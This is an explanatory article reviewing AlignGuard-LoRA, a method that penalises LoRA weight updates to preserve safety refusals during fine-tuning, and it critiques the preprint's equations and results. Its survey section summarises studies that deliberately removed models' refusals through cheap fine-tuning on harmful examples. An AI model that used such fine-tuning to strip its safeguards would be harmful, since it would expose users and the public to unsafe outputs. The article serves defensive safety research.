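# AlignGuard-LoRA: Fisher-guided regularization to preserve alignment during LoRA fine-tuning

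## How fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training

AlignGuard-LoRA is a method for fine-tuning a large language model (training it further on a new task) without weakening its existing safety behaviour. Amitava Das, Abhilekh Borah, Vinija Jain and Aman Chadha proposed it in an August 2025 preprint. It starts from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard, efficient way to fine-tune, and adds penalties to the training loss that discourage the weight changes most likely to disturb refusals. The preprint's main claim is that this reduces alignment drift, the loss of learned safety behaviour during later fine-tuning, by up to 50% on safety benchmarks without hurting performance on the new task. The usual measure of alignment drift is the refusal rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer.

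### Safety training and refusals

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then train it to be useful and to decline some requests. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence as supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reinforce the answers people want and discourage unsafe ones. Researchers call the result an aligned model.

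The refusals this process produces are oddly uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave two aligned models 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to the harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among answers to the ordinary instructions appeared about 1% of the time.

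### What LoRA changes

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, so every customised copy is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original weights and learned a small correction to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA uses W₀ + ΔW in its place, with

ΔW = AB,

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. (Hu, Shen and colleagues write the product as BA; the idea is the same.) One of the two factors starts at zero, so the model begins fine-tuning as an exact copy of the original. Training changes only A and B. Afterwards the developer can add the product into W₀, and the model runs as fast as it did before.

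*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights per layer as r(d + k). A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, the two thin factors together have 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 entries, about 0.4% as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, adapting two attention matrices per layer at rank 4 cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

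Even a low-rank update can change a model substantially. The rank limits how many independent directions a layer can change in, but not how far it can move along them. If refusals depend on only a few directions, a rank-8 update has enough capacity to remove the refusals.

### The evidence of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the foundational evidence that fine-tuning can weaken safety training in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and tested each on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the model fully followed the harmful instruction. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

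| Fine-tuning data | Examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Harmful | 100 | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | about 50,000 | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 14,624 | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 80,000 | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

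The harmful rows represent sabotage, and the ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The benign rows are the relevant ones for AlignGuard-LoRA because nobody intended harm in those runs. Qi and colleagues first removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, so the benign figures are for ordinary data with the refusals taken out, not the datasets as published.

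The same paper compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7b-Chat. With 100 harmful examples, the rates were nearly equal, at 80.6% for LoRA and 80.0% for full fine-tuning. On Alpaca, the rate was 25.2% for LoRA with batches of 16 examples and 16.1% for full fine-tuning with batches of 128. When Qi and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with batches of 16, the rate was 23.6%, and when they also raised the learning rate, it was 46.4%. The training settings mattered more here than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

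In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) set out to remove refusals from a much larger model, using one GPU and a budget under $200. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful prompts (95%), and the fine-tuned one refused 5 (0.6%). General ability did not suffer, as the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 0.62 to 0.63. A penalty such as AlignGuard-LoRA's can only help people who want to keep the refusals, because an attacker who runs the fine-tuning can leave the penalty out.

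### When safety survives, and who is measuring

By 2026, accidental safety loss looked far less predictable. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a severe case in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took aligned models that answered almost no harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 benign examples. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer, rose as high as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

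Guo and colleagues also tested the popular explanation that a few bad examples in the benign data cause the damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected benign examples that resembled harmful data and showed that training on them degraded safety. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, examples damaged safety to a comparable degree whether they were chosen for high conflict with safety, chosen for low conflict or drawn at random. If that holds generally, cleaning the data will not be enough, which is a reason to constrain the weight update itself. LoRA alone lessened the early collapse in safety, but its protection weakened as the amount of fine-tuning data grew.

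Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found a much milder effect. They ran LoRA on four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five benign datasets, for five passes through the data, and tested each checkpoint on 1,840 harmful questions. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell again. On average, only the smallest model became more harmful, and both 8-billion-parameter models finished about where they had started. Llama-3.1-8B gave 5.1% harmful answers before fine-tuning. At its most accurate checkpoint, it gave 6.9% after training on school mathematics and 3.6% after training on science questions. Qwen-3-4B fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after the mathematics training.

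These two findings are hard to reconcile. Guo and colleagues saw LoRA's protection weaken with more data, which counts against the early rise and later recovery as an explanation for why 100 examples look so destructive. The studies also differ in their starting models, test prompts and judges, and the prompts and judges alone make a large difference to the results.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues give the clearest example. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B answered safety prompts with single letters, and the automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of those letters unsafe. The measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, although the model had largely lost the ability to answer open questions. The choice of prompts could also reverse the conclusion. After the mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was much less harmful than before on one benchmark and more harmful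 on another. Counting refusals gave different results from measuring harmfulness, because the models sometimes answered a harmful prompt safely without refusing it.

Larger models have this problem too. Qi and colleagues' Llama model, tuned on Alpaca, had a harmfulness rate of 16.1% on their own prompts, judged by GPT-4, and 5.2% on a public prompt set, judged by a keyword search. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which followed the OLMo 3 models through their training stages, likewise warns that absolute rates from different evaluators are not interchangeable. So a figure like "up to 50% less drift" means little unless the reader knows which prompts and judge were used and whether the model could still write a coherent answer.

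How a model learned safety may also affect how easily it loses it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models lose stock refusals easily because they learn them easily. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps. They then trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions, pairing the harmful ones with either stock refusals or safe answers tailored to each request. Next, they fine-tuned each model on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. After this fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 41.9% to 79.8% with stock refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% with tailored answers.

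All three models ended up safer with the tailored answers, but it is less clear whether those answers slow the loss of safety. The rate of harmful answers rose by 26 percentage points with them and 38 without them in Llama, 60 and 63 in Mistral-7B, and 30 and 26 in Qwen2.5-7B. A very safe starting point did not guarantee that a model stayed safe. Preference training had brought one Mistral model down to 0.06% harmful answers, but the same kind of benign fine-tuning raised that to 75.4%.

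### Is this forgetting?

Neural networks are known to lose old skills while learning new ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on a new task changes weights that an old task depended on, and the new task's loss doesn't measure the damage. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that Llama 2 and Mistral models answered more harmful requests after training on benign mathematics, sentiment or code data, and describes this loss of safety as the same kind of forgetting.

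*RefusalGuard* (2026) argues that generic forgetting alone doesn't adequately explain the loss of safety, because fine-tuning displaces the particular internal structures that produce refusals. Its evidence comes from a model trained on ten harmful examples rather than a harmless task. But fine-tuning on benign data can also weaken safety much more than general ability. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), the jailbreak success rate of the model Kimi-Audio rose by 53 percentage points while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by 5. The damage is less selective in other cases. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a general conversation test dropped from 8.00 to 6.68 after Qi and colleagues tuned it on Alpaca.

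*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations, including that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer, that it sits in a sparse set of weights, and that models tend to revert towards their pretraining. "Forgetting" is probably a fair name for the change in behaviour but doesn't explain well what happens inside the model. Guo and colleagues halved the attack success rate of a damaged model by starting its answer with a refusal-style phrase, without changing its weights, so the model had evidently not lost everything it needed to refuse.

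### The Fisher matrix and elastic weight consolidation

To protect an old skill, one needs to know which weights it depends on. The Fisher information matrix is a way of measuring this. Let g be the gradient of log p(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to output y given input x, with respect to the weights. Then

F = E[g gᵀ],

where the average runs over inputs x from some dataset and outputs y drawn from the model's own distribution. If one changes the weights by a small amount δ, the output distribution shifts by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gap between two probability distributions). A direction in which F is large is one where a small step changes the model's answers a lot, on that dataset.

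In practice, researchers often use the empirical Fisher, which takes y from the training examples and averages g gᵀ over them. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix would still have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to work with. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only the diagonal, one number Fᵢ for each weight.

Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains on the new task B with the loss

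L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of task A and λ sets how much the old task counts. Each weight is on a spring that pulls it back to its old value, and Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring. If one weight has a Fisher value of 10 and another has 0.1, moving the first costs a hundred times as much as moving the second by the same distance. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Everything that task A's data imply about the weights is in the probability distribution over weights given those data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate that distribution by a bell curve centred on the old weights, with F as its precision, and the negative logarithm of such a curve is the quadratic penalty.

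They tested it on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in a new fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the old task better but kept the network from learning the new one properly. Weighting the penalty by Fisher information allowed both. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well. The method carries over to a chatbot if one treats refusing harmful requests as task A and the fine-tuning task as task B, though classifying digits is very different from refusing requests.

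Guo and colleagues' measurements partly support that analogy. They computed an empirical Fisher matrix on 100 safety prompts, with refusals as the target outputs, and found it more concentrated in a few leading directions than the Fisher matrix for science questions. But they also found that benign fine-tuning multiplied the leading safety value in one of the last layer's matrices by 11.2. A Fisher matrix computed only before fine-tuning may therefore understate how sensitive refusals become during training.

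The choice of dataset is essential. Elastic weight consolidation computes the Fisher matrix F on the old task before training on the new one. For safety, the old task's data are harmful prompts and their refusals. If F were computed on the new task's data instead, it would be large for the weights to which the new task is sensitive. The penalty would then hinder learning of the new task, and would protect refusals only where they happen to depend on the same weights.

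## How AlignGuard-LoRA splits and penalises the weight update

Elastic weight consolidation attaches a spring to each weight separately. AlignGuard-LoRA works with directions instead, a direction being a combination of weights that move together in fixed proportions. The idea is to penalise the part of a LoRA update that lies along the most sensitive directions and to give the rest more freedom. For each layer that LoRA adapts, the procedure has five steps:

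1. Estimate an empirical Fisher matrix F from the loss gradients of about 256 examples.
2. Find the eigenvectors of F and sort them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvector uᵢ is a direction, and its eigenvalue μᵢ measures how sensitive the model is to a small step along it.
3. Put the top m eigenvectors side by side in a matrix U_m and form P_A = U_m U_mᵀ.
4. Split the LoRA update AB into an alignment-critical component, ΔW_A = P_A(AB), and a task-specific component, ΔW_T = (I − P_A)(AB).
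5. Train A and B on the new task's loss plus penalties on the two components.

Multiplying the update by P_A keeps the part that lies in the chosen directions and removes the rest. Das and colleagues either fix m in advance or make it large enough for the top m eigenvalues to account for 80% of the total. In most layers of their Llama 3 model, 32 eigenvectors accounted for more than 85%.

The two components always add up to AB, so a layer computes the same output as it would under ordinary LoRA. The split affects training only through the penalties.

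The size of F is unclear. Das and colleagues define F over the layer's flattened weights, which would give it one row for every weight in the layer. But P_A multiplies AB from the left, so it has only one row per row of AB, or 4096 for a 4096 by 4096 layer. Keeping each gradient as a matrix G and averaging GGᵀ would give an F of that size. P_A would then select directions in the layer's output, regardless of the input that produced them.

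### The training objective

The full loss is

L = L_task + λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖² + λ_T‖H^½ΔW_T‖² + λ_NC[αE_RM + (1 − α)E_geo],

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X. L_task is the ordinary loss on the new task, and λ_A, λ_T and λ_NC set the strength of the penalties. E_RM and E_geo are the "Riemannian" and "geodesic" parts of the collision penalty, and α divides the weight between them.

The λ_A term, the Fisher penalty, is λ_A times the sum of μᵢ‖uᵢᵀΔW‖² over the m protected directions. Each direction contributes the squared length of the update along it, multiplied by its sensitivity μᵢ. For example, suppose two weights have F = diag(9, 1), so the first is nine times as sensitive as the second. Then F^½ = diag(3, 1), and the update (1, 1) has a penalty of 3² + 1² = 10 before multiplication by λ_A, with 9 coming from the first weight. If m = 1, the method protects only the first weight,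 so the penalty falls to 9 and the second weight's movement goes into ΔW_T.

This penalty limits how far a weight moves without freezing it. Suppose the new task's loss is ½(x − t)² when a weight moves by x, so the task alone would move it by t. With λ_A = 0.25, the sum of task loss and penalty is lowest when a weight with sensitivity 9 moves by 18% of t and one with sensitivity 1 moves by 67%.

The λ_T term restrains the task-specific component to keep training stable and limit overfitting. Das and colleagues try three matrices for H: the identity, which penalises all directions equally; the squared gradients of individual weights; and a Fisher estimate, which gives their best results. If H were the same matrix as F and λ_T equalled λ_A, the two penalties would add up to λ_A‖F^½ΔW‖², which is elastic weight consolidation with a fuller Fisher matrix and no split. The split therefore makes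 it possible to penalise the two components differently.

The collision terms compare the components with each other:

E_RM = Σᵢⱼ ηᵢⱼ ΔW_A,ij ΔW_T,ij, with ηᵢⱼ = 1 + βσ(|ΔWᵢⱼ| − τ)

E_geo = ⟨ΔW_A, ΔW_T⟩² / (‖ΔW_A‖² ‖ΔW_T‖²)

σ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in X and Y. E_RM is meant to discourage both components from changing the same weight, especially where the total change is large. E_geo is the squared cosine of the angle between the components, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel.

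### Which data the Fisher matrix describes

Das and colleagues describe the data used to compute their Fisher matrix, F, in different ways. In the main text and Appendix A, they compute F from the loss on the new task. In Appendix B, they average gradients over "alignment-sensitive tokens". In the preprint's FAQ, they use "held-out task-aligned samples" and say the curvature comes from task-aligned gradients, not alignment-only ones.

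Other passages leave it unclear which data the Fisher matrices are computed from. Das and colleagues report that the method needs no alignment supervision during fine-tuning, and they list a projection that favours alignment-only gradients as future work. Both remarks suggest that the matrices come from the new task's data. But they also recommend caching the matrices for each model and reusing them across tasks, which makes little sense if the matrices describe one task.

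What the method protects depends on the data used to compute the Fisher matrix. Suppose the new task depends mainly on one weight and refusals on another, so the task's Fisher matrix is diag(9, 0.1) and the refusals' is diag(0.1, 9). With the task's matrix and m = 1, the method labels the first weight alignment-critical. Moving the second weight by one unit then shifts the model's refusal behaviour by about ½ × 9 = 4.5 but adds nothing to the Fisher penalty. Moving the first weight by one unit shifts refusal behaviour by only 0.05 but adds 9 to the penalty.

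Using the task's own data has a further problem, which is that the Fisher weighting then has no effect on where training ends up. A short calculation, which is not from the preprint, shows why. Let δ be the update within the protected directions and δ* the one that would fit the new task best. Near that optimum the Fisher matrix F approximates the curvature of the task's loss, so the loss is roughly ½(δ − δ*)ᵀF(δ − δ*). Adding the penalty λ_AδᵀFδ moves the minimum to δ*/(1 + 2λ_A), which does not depend on F. At λ_A = 0.25, training covers two-thirds of the distance to δ* in every protected direction, however sensitive that direction is.

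Das and colleagues' justification also works better for refusals than for the new task. They expand a loss around the aligned weights and drop the gradient term, assuming the gradient there is about zero. That is reasonable for a loss on refusals, because the model has already learned them, but it is a poor assumption for the new task, because a model with a zero gradient would have nothing to learn from fine-tuning.

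In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining their matrix F_A on alignment data from the start. To second order, an update δ then reduces alignment by ½δᵀF_Aδ. The updates that keep this loss below a chosen limit fill an ellipsoid, which is longer in directions that affect alignment less.

Das and colleagues do offer evidence that their eigenvectors matter for refusals. They made synthetic LoRA updates along each eigenvector and measured the refusal rate on DriftCheck, their test set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. Directions with larger eigenvalues changed refusals more, and they call the correlation strong. (One FAQ answer defines the change as the refusal rate after the update minus the rate before, and another calls it a drop, so the two have opposite signs.)

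This is the right kind of test, because a direction that controls refusals should be protected regardless of which data revealed it. But a step along a very sensitive direction may disturb all of a model's answers, including refusals. Distinguishing this general disturbance from a specific effect on refusals would require measuring general ability after the same steps. The test also moves along only one eigenvector at a time, so it can't show that the thousands of directions left in ΔW_T are harmless when training moves along many of them together.

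Appendix B reports that the top eigenvectors are repeatable. Estimates from two separate batches had an average cosine similarity above 0.95 in layers 10 to 28, and about 0.87 in the early layers. But eigenvectors of a purely task-based matrix could be just as repeatable. Computing F on harmful prompts paired with refusals would remove most of the doubt, and it needn't take much compute, as Guo and colleagues used only 100 safety prompts for theirs.

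### Why the components cannot overlap

The collision penalty exists to stop the two components from overlapping, but under the split as defined their overall overlap is always zero:

⟨ΔW_A, ΔW_T⟩ = tr[(AB)ᵀP_A(I − P_A)AB] = 0,

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P_A² = P_A and P_A(I − P_A) = 0. Das and colleagues state this orthogonality themselves in Appendix A. Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use the same property in a method that corrects a LoRA update after training. They prove that the blocks they cut from an update with complementary projections are orthogonal in exactly this sense.

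The geodesic term is therefore zero for every A and B, although Das and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Its gradient is also zero, so the term cannot influence training. The only exception is the first step, when LoRA starts with AB = 0 and the formula becomes 0/0. An implementation needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid an error.

For example, suppose the only protected direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the update is (3, 1). The alignment-critical component is (2, 2), and the task-specific component is the remainder, (1, −1). Both components change both weights, but the products of their matching entries, 2 and −2, cancel when added.

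Das and colleagues argue that the penalty is still necessary because nonlinear optimisation can push the two components into shared regions of the weights. They present a heatmap in which about 20% of the entries show strong collisions. The example is consistent with that heatmap, since its individual products are not zero. But training cannot make their sum drift away from zero, because the method projects both components from the current AB at every step. Appendix A correctly notes that orthogonal weight changes may still interact inside a nonlinear network, but the geodesic term measures only the weights.

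The Riemannian term is the same sum of products with a weight η on each one. It would also be zero if every η were equal, but with unequal weights it can take either sign. In the example above, with β = 4 and τ = 0.01, it is about 1.8. If the protected direction is instead (2, 1)/√5 and the update is (1.2, −1.9), the components are (0.2, 0.1) and (1, −2), and the products are 0.2 and −0.2. The negative product has the larger η, so the term is about −0.08 and this overlap would lower the loss. When Das and colleagues motivate the penalty, they write the risk of interference with absolute values, which would prevent negative terms, but they omit the absolute values from the loss.

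The weights also vary little for small updates. Das and colleagues suggest a β of 3 to 5 and a threshold τ of 0.01. At β = 4, η is 2.99 for an entry of 0, 3.00 for an entry of 0.01, and 3.09 for an entry of 0.1. The sigmoid is too gradual to act as a threshold at 0.01, and increasing β scales its height without making it steeper.

The constant part of η cancels, leaving only these small differences. If no entry exceeds 0.01, then with λ_NC = 0.1 and α = 0.5 the Riemannian term is at most 0.00025 × ‖ΔW_A‖‖ΔW_T‖. For two components of equal size, that is at least 2,000 times smaller than the λ_T penalty with λ_T = 0.5 and H as the identity. Under these equations and settings, the collision penalty should barely affect small updates.

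An implementation could behave differently if it trained ΔW_A and ΔW_T as two separate low-rank updates instead of projecting both from one AB. The updates could then overlap, and both collision terms would have overlap to penalise. The FAQ describes the ablation without the split as merging the updates "into a single head", but the preprint's equations use a single AB throughout.

### Cost and settings

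Das and colleagues fine-tuned at LoRA rank 8 for 5,000 to 8,000 steps, with 64 sequences per batch and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between several descriptions of the other settings.

| Setting | One description | Another description |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each Fisher matrix | d by d | r by r, with r = 64 or 128 |
| When to compute P_A | once, at the start or from a cache | every 1,000 steps |
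| Added training time | under 15% | under 3% |
| λ_A | search grid from 0.01 to 0.2 | best value 0.25; elsewhere 0.6 to 0.8 |
| λ_T | search grid from 0.001 to 0.05 | best value 0.5 |
| Number of eigenvectors m | 20 to 30 | 64 |

The size of the Fisher matrix matters most. A 64 by 64 matrix cannot multiply an update with 4096 rows, and neither 64 nor 128 matches the LoRA rank of 8. With a 64 by 64 matrix, the recommended m = 64 would also keep every eigenvector, making P_A the identity and ΔW_T zero.

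Das and colleagues say that estimating the Fisher matrices takes under two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model with 24 adapted layers. The computation in their formula grows with the square of the matrix's width, so increasing the width from 128 to 4096 would multiply that part of the work by 1,024. Storing a 4096 by 4096 matrix for each layer is still practical, but storing a matrix over the layer's flattened weights is not, because it would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

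P_A can be computed once at the start of training or recomputed along the way. A projection from the start describes the aligned model, whose behaviour the developer wants to keep. Recomputing it can pick up directions that become sensitive later, but by then the model may already have lost some of its refusals. The strength of the penalties rises in a linear warm-up and then follows a cosine decay over 80% of the training steps. If that decay ends near zero, as such schedules often do, the penalties provide little protection in the last part of training.

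The recommended λ_A of 0.25 is just above the range of the main search grid, though a separate sensitivity test included it. The recommended λ_T of 0.5 is ten times the largest value in its grid. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues treated λ_A = 0.25, λ_T = 0.5, λ_NC = 0.1 and α = 0.5 as the recommended settings when they ran AlignGuard-LoRA as a baseline.

These values also put the larger coefficient on the component that is supposed to have more freedom. When H is the identity, the penalty for a unit step is 0.25μᵢ in a protected direction and 0.5 in any other, so the protected direction is penalised more only if its eigenvalue μᵢ is above 2. Das and colleagues plot the eigenvalues after scaling each layer's to sum to 1. If the penalty used those scaled values, it would be smaller in every protected direction than in the directions left for the new task.

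## What the paper measured and how well its numbers hold together

Das and colleagues base most of their safety claims on their DriftCheck test set (the abstract calls it DriftCaps). Its 5,000 safe prompts are mostly factual questions from MMLU. The 5,000 unsafe prompts come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, an OpenAI collection for testing moderation filters, and HateCheck, a set of tests for hate-speech detectors. Text written for a detector is meant to be classified, so it may contain no request for a chatbot to refuse.

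The model answers every prompt before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 labels each answer a refusal, compliance or hedging. People reviewed 1,000 of the labels. Das and colleagues give an inter-annotator agreement of 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then calculate an alignment drift score:

ADS = |R_before − R_after| + 0.5 × |T_before − T_after|,

where R is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and T is the toxicity of the answers. Lower is better. Because of the absolute values, a model that starts refusing more unsafe prompts also counts as having drifted. The safe prompts don't enter the score at all, so a model that began refusing ordinary questions could still do well on it. Das and colleagues track those false refusals separately and report that ordinary LoRA raised them by about 1.5%.

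### One model and two comparisons

Das and colleagues call the model in their experiments "Llama 3 (7B)", but Meta never released a Llama 3 of that size. The original Llama 3 models have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the 7-billion models belong to the two earlier generations. The layer-by-layer plots show 30 layers, whereas Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B both have 32. Anyone repeating the work would first have to find out which model to start from.

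Das and colleagues compare AlignGuard-LoRA with ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning, but not with other methods for preserving safety. The results can therefore show that the penalties work better than no protection, but not that they work better than a simpler method.

Das and colleagues used DriftCheck to confirm that the leading Fisher directions affect refusals, to choose λ_A, λ_T and m, and then to report the final result. In describing how they built it, they mention no separate set of prompts for tuning. Settings chosen on a test usually do somewhat better on that test than on new prompts, and ordinary LoRA had no such penalties to tune, so it would not have gained this advantage.

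### The main result

After fine-tuning on summarisation, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 91.3% to 71.4% with ordinary LoRA and rose to 92.3% with AlignGuard-LoRA. Das and colleagues describe this as a 50% relative reduction in alignment drift, but the figures imply a much larger one. LoRA lowered the rate by 19.9 percentage points, and half that drop would have left it at about 81%. AlignGuard-LoRA raised it by 1.0 point. Even if that rise counts as drift, as it does in the drift score, the reduction is 95%.

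With 5,000 prompts, the standard error of each refusal rate is about 0.4 points, so the one-point rise could easily be chance. The 20-point fall under LoRA is far too large to be chance, but it may not all be lost safety. A model trained to summarise may respond to a harmful prompt by restating it, which isn't a refusal but gives little help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar problem when models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety prompts with single letters.

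A separate experiment gives figures closer to the claimed 50%. Das and colleagues tried three choices of H, the matrix that weights the penalty on the task-specific component. For each, they measured refusal drift and the average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Choice of H | Refusal drift | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 13.2% | 85.1 |
| Squared gradients | 9.1% | 85.7 |
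| Fisher estimate | 7.4% | 86.3 |

Relative to LoRA's 19.9 points, these would be reductions of 34%, 54% and 63%. The fine-tuning tasks may have differed, so the table doesn't necessarily contradict the summarisation result, but it does suggest that AlignGuard-LoRA's benefit is less complete than the 92.3% figure implies.

The table also fits poorly with the idea behind the method. H acts only on the component that is supposed to be safe to change, yet changing H nearly halves the drift. Refusals may depend partly on directions outside the protected set. Or, because the two components share the factors A and B, a penalty on one may also restrain the other. Either way, the Fisher penalty on the protected directions doesn't account for all of the reduction in drift.

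Das and colleagues also report scores for social bias and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), where they treat lower as better. Full fine-tuning comes out ahead of AlignGuard-LoRA on both of these tests:

| Test | Ordinary LoRA | AlignGuard-LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench (over-refusal) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotyped answers) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

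This seems inconsistent with the claim that AlignGuard-LoRA halves the damage done by "traditional finetuning strategies". The over-refusal result can be reconciled with that claim, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests will also refuse fewer harmless ones. The CrowS-Pairs result is harder to interpret. On that benchmark's usual scale, a model with no preference for stereotypes scores 0.5, so if Das and colleagues used that scale, a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 would take the model further from neutral.

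### Task scores and ablations

The abstract claims that performance on the new task does not suffer, but the body of the preprint gives two different results. In the FAQ, AlignGuard-LoRA scores less than 0.4 points below ordinary LoRA on GLUE and matches or slightly exceeds it on summarisation. In Appendix G, the Fisher penalty alone raises average task scores by about 1.5 to 2 points, and the task-specific penalty adds another 1 to 1.5. A penalty can improve test scores by reducing overfitting, but a gain of at least 2.5 points is a different finding from a small loss. Both results are compatible with the weaker claim that the method lowers performance on these tasks only slightly, if at all.

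Das and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time to find out what each contributes.

| Part removed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Split into two components | Drift rises by 22% |
| Fisher penalty | Drift rises by 17.2% |
| Both collision terms | Drift rises by 14.8% |
| Geodesic term | Drift rises by 11.4% |
| Riemannian term | GLUE falls by 2.1 points; similarity between the components rises by 38% |
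| Task-specific penalty | Variance in task accuracy rises by 4–6% |

A summary elsewhere in the FAQ puts the effect of removing single components at 8–15%, which excludes the two largest entries here.

It is unclear whether the drift figures are percentage points or relative increases. If they are points, removing the Fisher penalty would lower the refusal rate from 92.3% to about 75%, most of the way back to ordinary LoRA, which would make the penalty the core of the method. If they are relative increases on a drift of 7.4%, removing it would add only 1.3 points of drift, and the penalty would be a refinement.

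Removing the geodesic term should change nothing, because the term is always zero under the preprint's equations. The reported 11.4% increase in drift is therefore a problem whether it is relative or in percentage points. A relative increase would be less than one point of drift and could come from variation between training runs, but an increase of 11.4 points would be hard to explain that way.

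The 38% figure has the same difficulty, because the cosine similarity between the components is zero with or without the Riemannian term.

Das and colleagues also report that the smallest angle between the subspaces spanned by the two components, ΔW_A and ΔW_T, grows from about 35° to more than 70° during training. A short calculation that is not in the preprint shows that neither value is possible under their equations. The columns of ΔW_A lie in the protected directions and the columns of ΔW_T lie in the directions perpendicular to them, so the angle between the column spaces is always 90°. The rows of both components are combinations of the same eight rows of B, so if either component has the full rank of eight, its row space contains the other's and the smallest angle is 0°. Measurements like these require two updates that can change independently, but the preprint describes only one.

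The appendix ends with three sample exchanges. In one, the original model refuses to explain how to make explosives from household chemicals, the LoRA model trained on StackExchange begins to answer, and the AlignGuard-LoRA model repeats the original refusal word for word. The examples illustrate the intended effect but not how often it occurs.

### The forgetting law

The preprint's other main result concerns general knowledge. When a model trains on new text, its loss on the kind of text it originally learned from tends to rise. Das and colleagues describe the new loss with the formula

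L = L₀ + A·D^β/N^α + E.

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens (words or pieces of words) and N is the number of model parameters. The exponent β describes how quickly forgetting grows with more data, and α describes how much it shrinks as the model gets larger. A sets the overall size of this effect. E is an increase in loss that does not depend on D or N.

This loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and it would barely change if the model stopped refusing harmful requests. Benign fine-tuning can damage safety much more than general ability, so less forgetting by this measure doesn't establish that a model is safer. Das and colleagues define the loss in one FAQ answer as covering refusals and toxicity control, but the experiments they describe measure it on held-out pretraining text.

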